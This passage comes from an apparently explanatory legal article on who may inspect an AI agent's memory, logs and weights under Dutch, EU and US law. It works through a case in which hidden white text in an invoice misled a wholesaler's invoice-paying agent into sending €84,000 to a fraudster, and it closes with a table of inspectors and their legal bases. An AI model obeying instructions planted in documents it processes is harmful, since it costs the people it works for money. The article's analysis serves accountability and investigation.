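This procedure suits an agent's records very well because it protects them from deletion without revealing anything to the opponent. It works for the wholesaler's server but not for one in California. A Dutch court can also order a third party to disclose data after calling everyone concerned to a hearing, but the supplier might struggle to enforce such an order against the American provider. The supplier would do better to ask the court to order the wholesaler to retrieve the log.

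The wholesaler can use the same rule itself, against the bank that received the €84,000, to find out who opened the account.

### Day 90: the auditor

Before restarting the agent, the wholesaler hires an outside auditor to check whether it would make the same mistake again. Her contract determines what she may see. She needs the preserved log, the system prompt and access to the same model version, so she can test it on invented invoices with and without the white text. The supplier could obtain her report, because an auditor doesn't have a lawyer's privilege under Article 194, though she might share in it if the wholesaler's lawyer hires her.

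### Why nobody asks for the weights

The wholesaler, its bank and the insurer want to know what the agent read and whether it ignored a warning, and they can't learn either from the weights. Someone might have reason to examine the model's internals if the same white text had fooled hundreds of companies' agents, but they would then be investigating the model rather than this payment.

The AI Act's powers over high-risk systems don't apply either, and won't after December 2027, because paying invoices isn't a high-risk use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, lists "serious harm to property" as a serious incident. But even if losing €84,000 qualified, the wholesaler wouldn't have to report it under Article 73, because its agent isn't high-risk. The American provider might have to report the loss to the AI Office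 if its model is advanced enough for a separate reporting duty to apply.

The Act does require the wholesaler to support its staff's AI literacy. An authority could ask how the wholesaler had trained whoever supervises the agent, but it would be unlikely to need the agent's log for that.

### Changing one fact

If the agent screened job applicants after 2 December 2027, it would be high-risk. National Law Review notes that the amendments moved this date from August 2026. The wholesaler would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so the 11-day deadline would matter less. Its bare list of tool calls probably wouldn't be enough. The national authority could demand the logs. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the agent's role, even if a person made the final decision.

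A Dutch company with 50 or more staff must also have a works council, which has a say over hiring policy and could ask how the agent ranks people. These rights will matter to many applicants, since Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that AI use in recruitment is rising sharply.

The European Union's amended Act lets the wholesaler use sensitive data to check such an agent for ethnic bias if other data won't do, but no other party may receive or access them. This seems to bar an outside auditor from seeing the data, so the auditor would have to rely on fictitious applications or on the wholesaler's own results.

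If the wholesaler ran an open-weight model on its own server, no provider would have a log to preserve. The wholesaler would hold every record, and a Dutch bailiff could seize them all, along with the disk. Anyone could study the weights, unless the wholesaler had retrained them. But if nobody had switched on full logging, investigators would have only the email, the memory, the list of tool calls and the bank's record.

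The wholesaler's position would not be very different if it had bought a finished agent from the American provider. The AI Office would supervise the provider and could order it to keep the log, but only to check compliance with the AI Act, which has few rules on paying invoices. If the Office opened proceedings, the provider could offer binding commitments to end them. The Office would have to publish any decision to accept those commitments, and the wholesaler might learn something useful from it.

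Finally, suppose a woman uses a consumer agent at home and it pays a false builder's invoice. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to her, and neither does the GDPR. In this case the provider is the controller of her data, so she can export her log or request a copy. Her bank can't use its terms to weaken her refund rights, though it could do so with a business customer. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the new payment rules will help consumers further by making banks bear more of the loss if they fail to take preventive measures.

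No regulator could inspect her agent's memory if she kept it on her own computer. Her builder might be able to inspect it, because Article 194 has no exception for private households. A judge would have to weigh her privacy against the builder's claim, and should let him see only what the agent recorded about the invoice.

### Who may inspect what

The table covers the whole subject. "Relevant parts" means the parts that bear on the question the inspector is entitled to ask.

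| Inspector | Memory | Logs | Weights | Legal basis | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a consumer agent | Data about her | Data about her | No | GDPR Article 15; provider's export tool; California privacy law | Proof of identity; masking of other people's data |
| Other person named in the records | Data about her | Data about her | No | GDPR Article 15; California privacy law | The holder can find her data and no exemption applies |
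| Company that runs the agent | Yes | Yes, if it or its processor keeps them | Only if open-weight or its own | Possession; contract with the provider | In Europe, warning to staff and a legitimate reason |
| Heirs | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | State laws on digital assets; national inheritance law | In most US states, the dead user's consent |
| Insurer | Relevant parts | Relevant parts | No | Insurance contract and insurance law | Needed to assess the claim |
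| Customer's bank | What the customer offers | What the customer offers | No | Agreement with the customer | Customer's cooperation |
| Data-protection authority (EU or UK) | Yes | Yes | Possibly | GDPR Article 58; Data Protection Act 2018 | Needed to enforce data-protection law |
| National AI Act authority | Relevant parts | Relevant parts; high-risk logs from December 2027 | Rarely | AI Act Articles 21 and 74 | Needed to enforce the AI Act |
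| AI Office | For agents it supervises | For agents it supervises | Yes, to evaluate a model | AI Act Articles 75a and 92 | For weights, documents were insufficient or there may be systemic risk |
| FTC or state attorney general | Relevant parts | Relevant parts; users' chats disputed | In theory | Civil investigative demand | Possible breach of consumer law |
| US bank examiner | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever | Federal banking law | A supervised bank runs the agent |
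| US police | Yes | Yes | Possible | Warrant; subpoena for some records | For stored chats, usually probable cause |
| European police | Yes | Yes | Possible | National criminal law; European Production Order | For contents under an EU order, a judge's approval and usually a three-year offence |
| US or UK intelligence agency | Possible | Possible | Unclear | Section 702; British warrants | In the US, foreign targets abroad; in the UK, approval by a minister and a judicial commissioner |
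| Opponent in a US lawsuit | Relevant parts | Relevant parts | Rarely, under supervision | Federal Rule 26 | Relevance and proportionality |
| Opponent in a Dutch lawsuit | Specific data | Specific data | Rarely | Articles 194 to 195a | Sufficient interest and no weighty objection |
| Consumer harmed by a defective agent in the EU | Relevant parts | Relevant parts | Rarely | Product Liability Directive, Article 9 | A plausible claim; products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
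| Outside auditor | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed, usually on the developer's servers | Contract | Holder's consent and, in Europe, a GDPR ground |
| Incident investigator | As for the body she works for | As for the body she works for | Rarely | That body's powers or contracts | No independent AI investigator exists yet |
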